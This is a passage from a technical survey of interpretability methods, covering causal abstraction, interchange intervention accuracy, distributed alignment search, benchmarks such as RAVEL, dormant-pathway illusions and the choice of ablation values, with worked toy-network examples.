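4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights, if numbers have unlimited precision. They concede that the third can fail, for instance when a language model's last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but they cite evidence that real models can still produce all their tokens. The fifth assumption means the network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input. Given the other four, this agreement guarantees that some map reaches a perfect IIA, so reaching it adds no evidence about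 how the network works inside.

The AND network is small enough to show the idea of the proof. It has four possible inputs: 1 (false, false), 2 (false, true), 3 (true, false) and 4 (true, true). It outputs "true" when the values of its two hidden units add up to more than 1.

1. The map sends the activations for input k to the coordinates (k, k), so either coordinate alone is enough to identify the input.
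2. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable V, and the second is spare. Swapping V with input 2 as the base and input 3 as the source gives the coordinates (3, 2). No input produces this pair, because ordinary inputs always give two equal numbers.
3. The pair contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. If V copies the first input and the output is V AND x₂, then V is true on the source and x₂ is true on the base, so the answer should be "true".
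4. The inverse function has to send (3, 2) to some activations, and whoever designs the map can choose them freely. Setting both hidden units to 0.6 makes the network answer "true".

The simple pairing of V₁ with h₁ failed on this same base and source. The designer can treat the other eleven pairs of unequal numbers the same way and reach an IIA of 100% on all 16 swaps.

A different algorithm for AND sets V to true exactly when the two inputs are equal, and outputs V AND x₁. With the same base and source, V is false, so the output should be "false". The designer can send (3, 2) to 0.2 and 0.2 instead, and the network outputs "false". Because the designer chooses the result of each swap, both algorithms pass every possible test on the same network, although they predict opposite results for the same base and source.

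The general proof is similar. With countably many inputs, swaps can produce only countably many combinations of coordinates. But uncountably many settings of the activations lead to each output, because a small enough change to the activations does not change the winning output. The designer can therefore always find an unused setting that gives the right output.

### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

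Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that it exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data, so they also trained three kinds of map. The identity map swaps individual neurons chosen by a step-by-step search. The linear map is a learned orthogonal matrix, which can rotate and reflect. The most flexible map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. Adding layers or widening them makes it more powerful.

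They first used a small three-layer network that takes four short vectors and decides, with more than 99% accuracy, whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. One candidate algorithm computes both comparisons and then checks whether they agree, and another computes only the left comparison as a separate step. With linear maps, the IIA of both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores the comparisons. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so this evidence disappeared.

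The RevNets also scored well on untrained networks with random weights. For the algorithm with both comparisons, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with 50% for random guessing. That figure is the best of five runs.

A third candidate algorithm copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. By the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and further experiments suggested that the network keeps the information the map would need. Sutter and colleagues attributed the failure to a RevNet that was not powerful enough. So in practice, researchers with limited maps cannot align a network with every algorithm, even if a perfect map exists.

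The language-model experiments used the indirect object task and Pythia models of four sizes. The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and the algorithm uses it to pick the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two smaller models after training.

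The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave it nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training started. RevNets of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and the linear map came close only on the fully trained model.

These networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, yet the maps succeed in much the same way as in the proof. Training adjusts the map until the swapped activations make the rest of the network produce the right name. The map cannot help when the base and the source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the network gives its own answer. Mueller and colleagues drop inputs that the model gets wrong. On an untrained network, this would remove many of the test cases, and the small number left would make an evaluator suspicious.

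Sutter and colleagues measured all these IIA scores on held-out pairs with the same structure as the training pairs. This usual precaution against overfitting did not reveal a failure that appeared in a slightly harder test. When none of the names in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences, the learned map failed to generalise and its IIA was low. The task, the type of sentence and the kind of swap were unchanged, so the map had a narrow range of invariance even within its own intervention family.

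This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that the network encodes its variables linearly, and may miss those that it encodes in some other way. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If researchers allow unlimited maps instead, they can align almost anything, so a high IIA means little. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

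### Counting the explanations of one small network

Restricting alignment maps does not make an explanation unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this by searching through the possible explanations of very small networks, without any complex maps.

In the main example, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then followed the two strategies that interpretability researchers use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They listed every circuit in the network and ran each on its own, with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

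For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. A reading was valid if the neuron's activations matched the gate's output, given the readings of the neurons that feed into it. One neuron can have several valid readings. For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If an activation of 1 or more counts as true, the neuron is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as true, it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

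The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for where it fits in the network. The researchers listed 56 logical formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tried two of them by hand. For each, they searched for neurons that could represent the formula's intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each formula. Together, the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations of one small network, most of them incompatible with each other.

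| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| What an explanation had to pass | No errors when the circuit runs alone, and a consistent gate for every neuron | IIA of 100% |
| Explanations of the XOR network | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians come from a larger set of networks trained on various logic gates, excluding those for which the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts for these networks are lower bounds, because the researchers tried only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

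The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but the change beyond four was not statistically significant. A network with spare capacity seems to allow more rival explanations.

The XOR task tests each explanation on only four inputs, sometimes with small random noise added, but many circuits can also pass on images. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last layers, using the activations that real images produced there. They found 3,209 circuits that passed. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

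Running a circuit alone is only one kind of test, and some of these rivals might fail others. In the toy network with two redundant hidden units, for example, ablating h₁ was enough to rule out the account with only h₁ and c. Similarly, the IIA of a mapping depends only on swaps of the neurons the mapping uses, so a perfect score gives no information about the other neurons.

### Values that no input produces

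A perfect IIA also leaves open what happens when someone inserts a value that never occurs in an ordinary run. Lorenz and Tull (2026) make this limit exact in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, which uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, to unify the various definitions of causal abstraction.

The strictest of the standard definitions is constructive abstraction. It assigns each variable of the simple model its own block of variables in the detailed model, and a rule for converting the block's values into the variable's value. Setting a block to any value must have the same effect as setting the corresponding variable to the converted value. In an example that Lorenz and Tull take from earlier work, 99 people vote on a petition after seeing advertisements. The simple model replaces their votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the petition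 passes if it gets more than 49 votes. If someone sets the first group's votes by hand, only the group's total should affect whether the petition passes.

Interchange abstraction requires this only for values that the detailed model produces. Lorenz and Tull prove that it is the same as constructive abstraction restricted to block values that come from some input, where different blocks can take their values from different inputs. If no combination of advertisements and personal circumstances gets more than 25 people in the first group to vote yes, no interchange test will insert 30 yes votes there. An interchange test can still combine block values in a way that no single input does, as when the AND network had 0.45 in one unit and 0.5 in the other.

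A perfect IIA may not constrain the result of zero ablation at all. Suppose two networks each have a hidden unit with an activation of 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the rest. The first network answers "yes" when the unit is above 5, and the second answers "yes" when it is above 5 or below 1. The explanation for both is that the unit is either low or high, and the answer is "yes" when it is high. Interchanges can insert only 4 or 6, so they cannot distinguish the networks, and the explanation gets an IIA of 100% on both. But if the unit is set to zero, the first network answers "no" and the second answers "yes".

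The average activation is 5, which no input produces either, so IIA does not cover average ablation in this example. It does cover replacing the unit's value with its value on another input, as long as the ablated components match the blocks in the explanation. It would also cover zero ablation if some input made the unit's value zero. An attention head outputs a long list of numbers, and probably no input makes all of them exactly zero.

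The same gap limits the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which covers only interventions that insert values the network can produce. Their proof depends on there being only countably many such values, so the theorem does not guarantee a perfect map when the evaluator can insert any value.

### Explanations that the tests cannot separate

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe these cases in general terms in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that evidence about a network usually picks out an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the experiments performed cannot tell apart. For example, looking at two iron filings and weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it is the same for every hypothesis in the class and differs between classes.

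In the hidden unit example, interchange tests can't distinguish the two networks' ways of using the unit, but zero ablation can. IIA can't distinguish the 159 perfect mappings for the XOR network. With unlimited alignment maps, it also can't distinguish the algorithms that solve the task, under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions. A score should therefore come with a list of the interventions used to compute it, much as Asiaee requires for his choice of Π.

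Joshi and colleagues also sort claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung covers associations, such as whether certain activations go along with the model refusing a request. The second covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a model that did not refuse a given prompt would have refused it if the activations had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. For example, most circuit research ablates components and measures the average effect over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues hold that this supports a claim about that ablation on those prompts, but not the claim that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises.

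They then say that counterfactuals for the same prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too strong for changes to activations. Counterfactuals are hard to check in medicine because a patient who took a drug cannot go back and not take it, with everything else the same. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt again with the same weights, change the activation and see the new output. If the network picks its words at random, the researcher can compare the probabilities or fix the random numbers. Lorenz and Tull also point out that in interpretability, unlike in most of science, the low-level model is perfectly known. Joshi and colleagues accept this kind of conclusion in their own example, where the third rung allows them to conclude that the intervention would have caused a refusal in this run.

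Their claim is more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had not taken the request for a joke. A researcher cannot answer this by rerunning the network without knowing which change to the activations removes only the idea that the request is a joke. Joshi and colleagues note that testing whether a network treats sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which only one of them changes. Sutter and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since the alignment map determines which change to the activations counts as a change to the variable.

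The scores fall on different rungs. Each swap used to compute an IIA answers a third-rung question by experiment, because it involves one base input and one source input. Faithfulness, as Mueller and colleagues define it, compares averages over prompts, so it belongs on the second rung.

### Simpler maps, wider tests or several explanations

One reply to these results is to limit the complexity of the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues' theorem would then not apply, because it requires maps of any complexity. Their experiments also give this reply some support. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope for a map that reveals what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes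 higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute to the score itself.

The same problem arose earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers. Researchers proposed checking how much a probe could memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, and measuring how briefly its results can be described. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals resolved the problem.

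Restricting the maps to simpler ones does not remove the other two results. The XOR mappings attach variables directly to groups of neurons, and there were still 159 of them. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help much. The researchers ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron, and report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. The gap between interchange and zero ablation also remains, even when the block is a single neuron and the map is the identity.

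Testing on new families of interventions goes further. It can catch the maps that researchers can actually train, since even new names were enough to expose the one that Sutter and colleagues tried. It is less useful against the map that the theorem promises, because the theorem covers every input, including those with new names. Only values that no input produces fall outside the guarantee. Testing such values also closes the gap that Lorenz and Tull describe, but only for the values tested.

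Wider tests should also reduce the number of rival circuits, as ablating h₁ does in the toy network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter form of abstraction in which each step of the simple model has to match a part of the detailed one. The XOR results give some reason for caution here, because the gate readings already had to agree step by step on the test inputs, and each circuit still had hundreds of readings that did. Some explanations may also be impossible to tell apart by any intervention. The XOR researchers compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

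Someone could also accept several explanations as long as they are useful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats this as reasonable if the aim is to predict or control a network. Each of the 159 perfect mappings predicts the results of its own swaps, so the lack of a unique answer does not matter for that purpose. Joshi and colleagues similarly ask whether an equivalence class is narrow enough for the task, but they warn that success on a convenient measure may not carry over to new conditions.

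Usefulness is a weaker defence of Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps. A map that makes an untrained model name the right person gives some control over its output, but the ability to do the task comes from the map, and the control was lost when the names changed. The gap in interchange tests does not matter to someone who only wants to predict the effects of swaps. However, someone who plans to disable a behaviour by setting a component to zero needs to know what that will do, and two explanations with perfect IIA can give opposite answers.

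## Interchange experiments on language models

With a flexible enough alignment map, almost any explanation can pass an interchange test. Researchers testing language models mostly allow much simpler maps, so a high score is some evidence for the explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on which swaps they scored and whether they had already used those swaps to find the map.

### A thousand sentence pairs

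In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine quantifiers, negations and adjectives, as in "every baker eats no bread". BERT answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

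An algorithm can solve this task by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. It works out how their objects are related, combines that with the relation between the verbs, and continues up to the whole sentence. For each of these relations, Geiger and colleagues wrote a causal model that computes it as a variable and uses it to reach the answer. They then looked for a place in BERT that stores the same relation. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had classified correctly and ran all one million ordered swaps at each candidate location.

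They represented the results as a graph, rather than an average, with a point for each sentence pair. They joined two points if the swaps in both directions gave the answer the causal model predicted, then searched for the largest group in which every point is joined to every other. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network on such a group with respect to that variable. The groups in BERT covered a substantial share of the 1,000 examples for almost all the relations. The groups in the LSTM were much smaller.

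The size of the largest group can still overstate how good an explanation is, because swaps between two examples with the same relation between their objects pass even at a location that plays no part in the computation. Geiger and colleagues required each group to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, but the rest could be swaps that should leave it unchanged. They also used the same 1,000 examples to find the best location for each relation and to report its result, so they did not check the group sizes on held-out pairs.

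### Learning which directions to swap

These experiments replaced the whole activation vector at a location. A smaller swap has to pick out the part of the vector that stands for the variable, and that part need not be a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show why in their 2023 work on alignments, using a network that computes AND from two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
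O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is "true" if O is above zero. Suppose the causal model's variable V₁ copies the first input, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping V₁ should make the answer "true", but swapping the neuron h₁ gives O = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". The network has only rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, so x₁ equals 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂. Swapping that combination and leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged gives O = 0.08, or "true". Every possible swap along these directions succeeds.

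Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. Let h_b and h_s be the activations of a layer on the base and on the source. A is a matrix with k rows, each of which is a direction of length one at right angles to the others. The swap produces

h′ = h_b + AᵀA(h_s − h_b)

This gives the base the source's values along the k directions and leaves everything else as it was. The causal model supplies the answer y* that the swap should produce, and training adjusts A to minimise

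loss(A) = sum over pairs (b, s) of −log p(y* | h′)

where p(y* | h′) is the probability that the network gives to y* when it continues from h′. The network's own weights stay fixed. With several variables, each gets its own block of directions from a single rotation matrix. Researchers still choose the layer and the number of directions by trying several.

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to the pair-comparison task that Sutter and colleagues later reused. They trained the rotation on 640,000 swaps and set aside 19,200 for testing, although the captions of their results label the scores as training accuracies. Training and test accuracy probably differ little, since a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters. In the first layer, the causal model that computes both equalities reached an IIA of 100%, while the best group of neurons they found by brute force reached 60%. A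 rival causal model that stores only the first object solves the task equally well on ordinary inputs, but its IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance. So with linear maps, IIA distinguished two explanations that the network's answers on ordinary inputs could not.

In their second experiment, a perfect score was misleading. They trained BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi", where the answer depends on whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentence contains a negation. DAS found directions in the ninth layer that matched both variables with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the directions for entailment, to see whether part of them held the identity of a single word. Swapping just that part had the predicted effect 98% of the time. BERT had stored the two words separately, and the score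 was perfect because swapping both words also swapped the relation between them.

The descriptions "this layer stores the entailment relation" and "this layer stores the two words" both predict every swap of the full set of directions, so testing more held-out pairs would not have separated them. Swapping at a new site, made up of half of the original directions, did. In the equality network, the same procedure stayed close to chance, so that layer seems to store the relation itself.

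Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on frozen networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, which holds for their small networks but is hard to reconcile with the result for the larger ones. Activations in language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a DAS score needs a baseline that shows how much the search could have produced on its own.

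### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

An IIA measures whether a swap changes what it should, but it may not measure whether the swap also changes things it shouldn't. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests both. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If a set of directions holds the continent, swapping them should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

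The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share that leave the other attributes at the base's values, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

A swap that does nothing has an Iso of 1 and a Cause of 0, so it scores 0.5. Swapping the network's entire representation of the city gives a Cause near 1 and an Iso near 0, so it also scores about 0.5. Scores therefore mean little unless they are well above 0.5. The two attributes may not be fully separable in the network, so a perfect score may be impossible for any method.

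RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, it has 3,552 entities, six attributes and 150 prompt templates. Huang and colleagues test generalisation in two ways. In the Entity setting, they train on half of the entities, tune on a quarter and test on the rest, using the same templates throughout. In the Context setting, they split the templates instead and use the same entities throughout. They mostly keep prompts that the model answers correctly.

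They compared several ways of finding the directions in Llama 2 7B, an open language model. The best was multi-task DAS (MDAS), a version of DAS that they trained on both demands at once, but the features it found in early layers failed on unseen entities. A map can therefore correctly predict the results of interventions on the cities it was trained on without locating where the model stores a city's continent. Even a method that passes in both settings has passed only held-out pair tests, because the site and the kind of value stay the same.

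### Scores on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues made this kind of test one half of their benchmark, the causal-variable track. A researcher submits a location in the network and a map that says which features there stand for a given variable, and the benchmark scores the submission by IIA. In the question-answering task, well-chosen source inputs separate two variables, the position of the correct option and its label. Suppose the base labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, while the source labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. After the swap, the model should answer "A" if the position was transferred and "D" if the label was.

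*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) lists the benchmark's published scores beside those of its own method, PSI. The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three score columns are for Gemma 2 2B and the last is for Llama 3.1 8B. The carry columns are for two-digit addition. Sparse autoencoder features come from a separate network trained to reconstruct activations from many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

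| What the swap replaces | Answer label | Answer position | Carry (Gemma) | Carry (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random directions | 19 (28) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Selected neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Directions from DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
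| Directions from PSI | 94 (99) | 76 (92) | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

Swapping the whole vector transfers the answer label perfectly at the best layer. This reveals little about how the model finds the label, since a late enough layer already holds the answer. Random directions give a more useful baseline. Swapping along them presumably changes almost nothing, so they succeed on the swaps where the answer should stay the same. On a scale where random directions score 0 and a perfect result scores 1, DAS at its best layer scores 0.90 on answer position, 0.53 on the carry in Llama and only 0.12 on the carry in Gemma.

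Gemma's low score has at least two possible explanations. Gemma may not add with a carry variable of this sort, or it may encode the carry in a form that a small set of directions cannot capture. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, found that non-linear methods substantially improved results on the causal-variable track. That would fit the second explanation, but a more powerful map can also raise the score by supplying structure that the model lacks, as the theorem on arbitrary maps implies.

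For the question-answering task, however, Chang and colleagues came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS on Gemma with a method that does not train a rotation. It records how swapping each candidate part of the network changes the output, then matches these effects to the effects of swapping each causal variable. The high DAS scores on this task therefore owe little to the freedom that training a rotation gives.

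The benchmark's private test set introduces new names. Muratore and Mathis went further and changed the labels on the answer options. They froze the directions for answer position that they had trained on the original labels, then ran swaps on relabelled questions. When both prompts had lowercase labels, every swap succeeded. When the source had digit labels and the base had the original ones, 92.4% to 95.8% succeeded. When the base had digit labels, only 45.3% to 49.3% did, although Gemma answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly.

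The DAS and PSI directions behaved alike, so the failure is not a quirk of one training method. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the directions encode the position independently of the source's labels, but that the model does not rely on these directions alone when the base has digits. The explanation "Gemma reads the answer position from these directions" thus has a range of invariance that includes new letters but not digits, a limit that the original test questions could not have revealed.

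### A score that sees only answers

PSI also shows how little of a causal model IIA checks. The evaluator uses the causal model's answer after a swap but ignores how the model reached it. Muratore and Mathis therefore do without an executable causal model. For the answer position, they specify only the possible answers, which are the prompt's own labels in order, and a rule that the base should take on the source's position. They then measure how the network divides its probability among the source's options and train the directions to reproduce that division in the base.

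In the table, this two-part declaration does about as well as DAS, which gets its targets by running a full algorithm. Muratore and Mathis report that the two are on par when they have the same amount of data and training. At one site in Gemma, full supervision with hand-built pairs reached 91.4%, and random pairing with a larger pool of prompts reached 90.8%. A high IIA for answer position is therefore evidence that the position passes through these directions. It does not support any particular story about how the model matched the question to the option, since the score would be the same for every algorithm that gives the same answers after the swap. (The carry is a partial exception, because writing down the two possible sums already takes knowing what a carry does.)

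Reading the targets from the network also lets researchers study questions that the network gets wrong, which RAVEL and the benchmark mostly drop. Muratore and Mathis trained directions on 2,241 school science questions, 79.7% of which Gemma answers correctly, and tested them on 589 pairs of held-out questions. In 111 of these pairs, Gemma had answered the source question wrongly. After a swap in these pairs, Gemma gave the source's wrong answer to the base question 85.9% of the time with directions trained on its own probabilities, and 72.1% with directions trained on the correct answers. The directions trained on correct answers did slightly better on the benchmark's score, 71.5% to 70.0%, but that score uses only correctly answered questions. It therefore ranks the worse explanation higher if the goal is to explain Gemma's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

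They then tried an intervention that needs no source prompt, in which a small trained controller writes a requested answer into the directions. This comes closer to a held-out family test, since half of the requests in training matched no particular prompt. Gemma gave the requested option in 81.7% of cases on the question-answering task when the controller was fitted to frozen DAS directions. But the controller did just as well, at 83.9%, with the directions along which the activations vary most, and it reached 34.2% with random ones. So the ability to set an answer this way is weak evidence that DAS has found the variable that the network uses.

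### Dormant pathways

A more basic worry is that a swap might produce the right answer by a route that the network never takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A network with one input and three hidden units, similar to an example of theirs, shows how this can happen:

h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
h₃ = x
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but does not affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 3, the units (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (1, 0, 1) in the base and (3, 0, 3) in the source. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds 1 to each of them, which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2h₂ + h₃ = 3, the same as if the swap had replaced x.

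The same calculation works for any base and source, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, including on held-out pairs. The swap uses the information in a disconnected unit to change the value of a dormant one, so h₂ is 1 after the swap even though it is 0 on every input. Patching a whole component would never do this, but patching a direction that spans components can.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported the effect in the indirect object task, in factual recall and in a toy network. They did not reject the method altogether, and showed a case where the swap behaved as it should after earlier circuit analysis had indicated where to look. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024) argues that the formal definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and welcome, and that the illusions seen in practice came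 from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger, who helped create DAS, is an author of both the reply and the later conference version of the critique.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "illusion", and no experiment will settle that. Whether a given set of directions works through a dormant pathway is an empirical question, though, and interventions at other sites can answer it. On the explanation that the diagonal direction carries x and the output depends on x only through it, three units allow these tests:

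| Intervention on the base (x = 1) | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the diagonal direction from the source (x = 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Swap everything except that direction | 1 | 1 |
| Swap h₃ alone | 1 | 3 |
| Set h₁ to zero | 0 | 1 |

The false explanation passes the natural check in the second row because the swap's changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel out. Only the last two interventions, which act on parts of the network that the explanation did not single out, show that it is false.

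In a language model, nobody knows in advance which units correspond to h₃. A researcher can use components that earlier ablations identified, or split the learned directions and swap the pieces separately. In the toy network, swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone has no effect. If Wu and colleagues are right about the practical cases, directions from better training should pass such tests. If they still fail, training is not the only problem. Two years later, Muratore and Mathis list the dormant pathway among the limitations of their own work, so a good IIA has not settled the question.

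### The inputs on which an explanation holds

An average can also hide the fact that an explanation works perfectly on some inputs and fails on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, return to the graph from the 2021 experiments to find out which inputs an explanation works on. They join two inputs if swaps in both directions match the causal model, and look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Finding the largest such group is too slow for big graphs, so they grow groups from the best-connected inputs. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

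A bucket is a set of inputs in which any input can serve as base or source for any other, and the explanation predicts the results of nearly all these swaps. In Woodward's terms, it is a measured part of the explanation's range of invariance. The map covers that range only across choices of input, because the site and type of intervention stay fixed.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute

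output = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. DAS found a place before the final token where the output variable had an IIA of about 78%. The buckets showed that the explanation held when o₁ AND o₂ was false, in which case the output equals o₃. The place held only o₃. The size of the score fits this: a site with nothing but o₃ would fail when the source has o₃ false and the two inputs disagree about o₁ AND o₂, which happens on 3/16 of random pairs, and would score 81%.

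This showed them which variable the causal model lacked. They added o₁ AND o₂ and repeated the search until they had the full formula. They conclude that the network follows this structure rather than the logically equivalent (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). The network's ordinary answers cannot rule out the second formula, and a single score of 78% would not have supported either formula.

The second test used prompts that list ten people, each of whom fills a container with a drink, and end with a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The explanation was that Gemma 2 2B stores the position of the right person in the list and then looks up the name there. The results of swapping activations at layer 15 matched this explanation in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The buckets separated questions about the first three people and the last one, where the explanation worked, from questions about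 the six in the middle, where it didn't. Other researchers had already found this pattern by checking one position at a time.

Within the good bucket, a swap from the first person to the last should change the answer, so the explanation passes a real test there. The boundary also carried over to new prompts. A classifier that used only the position selected inputs with 90% IIA, and one that used sparse autoencoder features from Gemma selected inputs with 98% IIA. Readers can use this boundary to judge when to trust the explanation, which they could not do with an overall average.

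High scores inside a bucket need more careful interpretation when its inputs are too alike. Li and colleagues used RAVEL's prompts to train MDAS to isolate, in Llama 3.1 8B, the language spoken in a city. On held-out data, its IIA was only 14.3%. The buckets included one group dominated by English-speaking cities and another by Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities formed a loose group with a very low score. They infer that MDAS preserved the other attributes by collapsing language into a few coarse clusters.

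The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions that do nothing would pass any swap that shouldn't change the answer. If the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, for example, the causal model predicts "English" before and after the swap. The same applies in the logic task when o₁ AND o₂ is true, because the output is then true whatever o₃ is. The 2021 experiments required each group to include at least one swap that should change the answer, which would exclude a bucket with only one language. A stricter rule would score the swaps that should change the answer separately from those that shouldn't, as RAVEL does with Cause and Iso.

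## Ablation and patching experiments on circuits

An interchange test needs a causal model that predicts the answer after each swap. Many circuits lack one, so researchers instead ablate everything outside the circuit, and the score depends on the replacement values they insert. If the explanation has a wide range of invariance, a circuit that scores well under one replacement value should also score well under another.

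### Four ways to switch a component off

Suppose a network has two units, v and k. Unit v is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Unit k is 5 on 90% of inputs and 25 on the other 10%, regardless of the right answer. The network answers "yes" when v + k is above 5. If the two answers are equally common, it is right 95% of the time, because it always answers "yes" when k is 25. Someone claims that v alone determines the network's answers, and ablates k to check.

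| Value put in place of k | What-if question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if k wrote nothing? | 50% |
| Mean: k's average, which is 7 | What if k wrote its average on every input? | 50% |
| Resampled: k's value on another input | What if k had processed a different input? | 95% |
| Optimal: the constant that does least damage, such as 5 | How well could the network do if k told it nothing about the input? | 100% |

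With unit k set to 0, the sum never exceeds 5, and with k set to 7 it always does, so at either value the network gives the same answer for every input. Unit k holds no information about the right answer, but the network works only when k is near 5. Resampling usually keeps it there, though the resampled network agrees with the original on only 91% of inputs because the two make mistakes on different inputs.

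Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last method in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*. They point out that an ablation removes information and can also pass a misleading value to later parts of the network. Choosing the least harmful constant minimizes the second harm. But the researcher is then fitting a value to the score, and here the ablated network scores better than the network it is supposed to explain.

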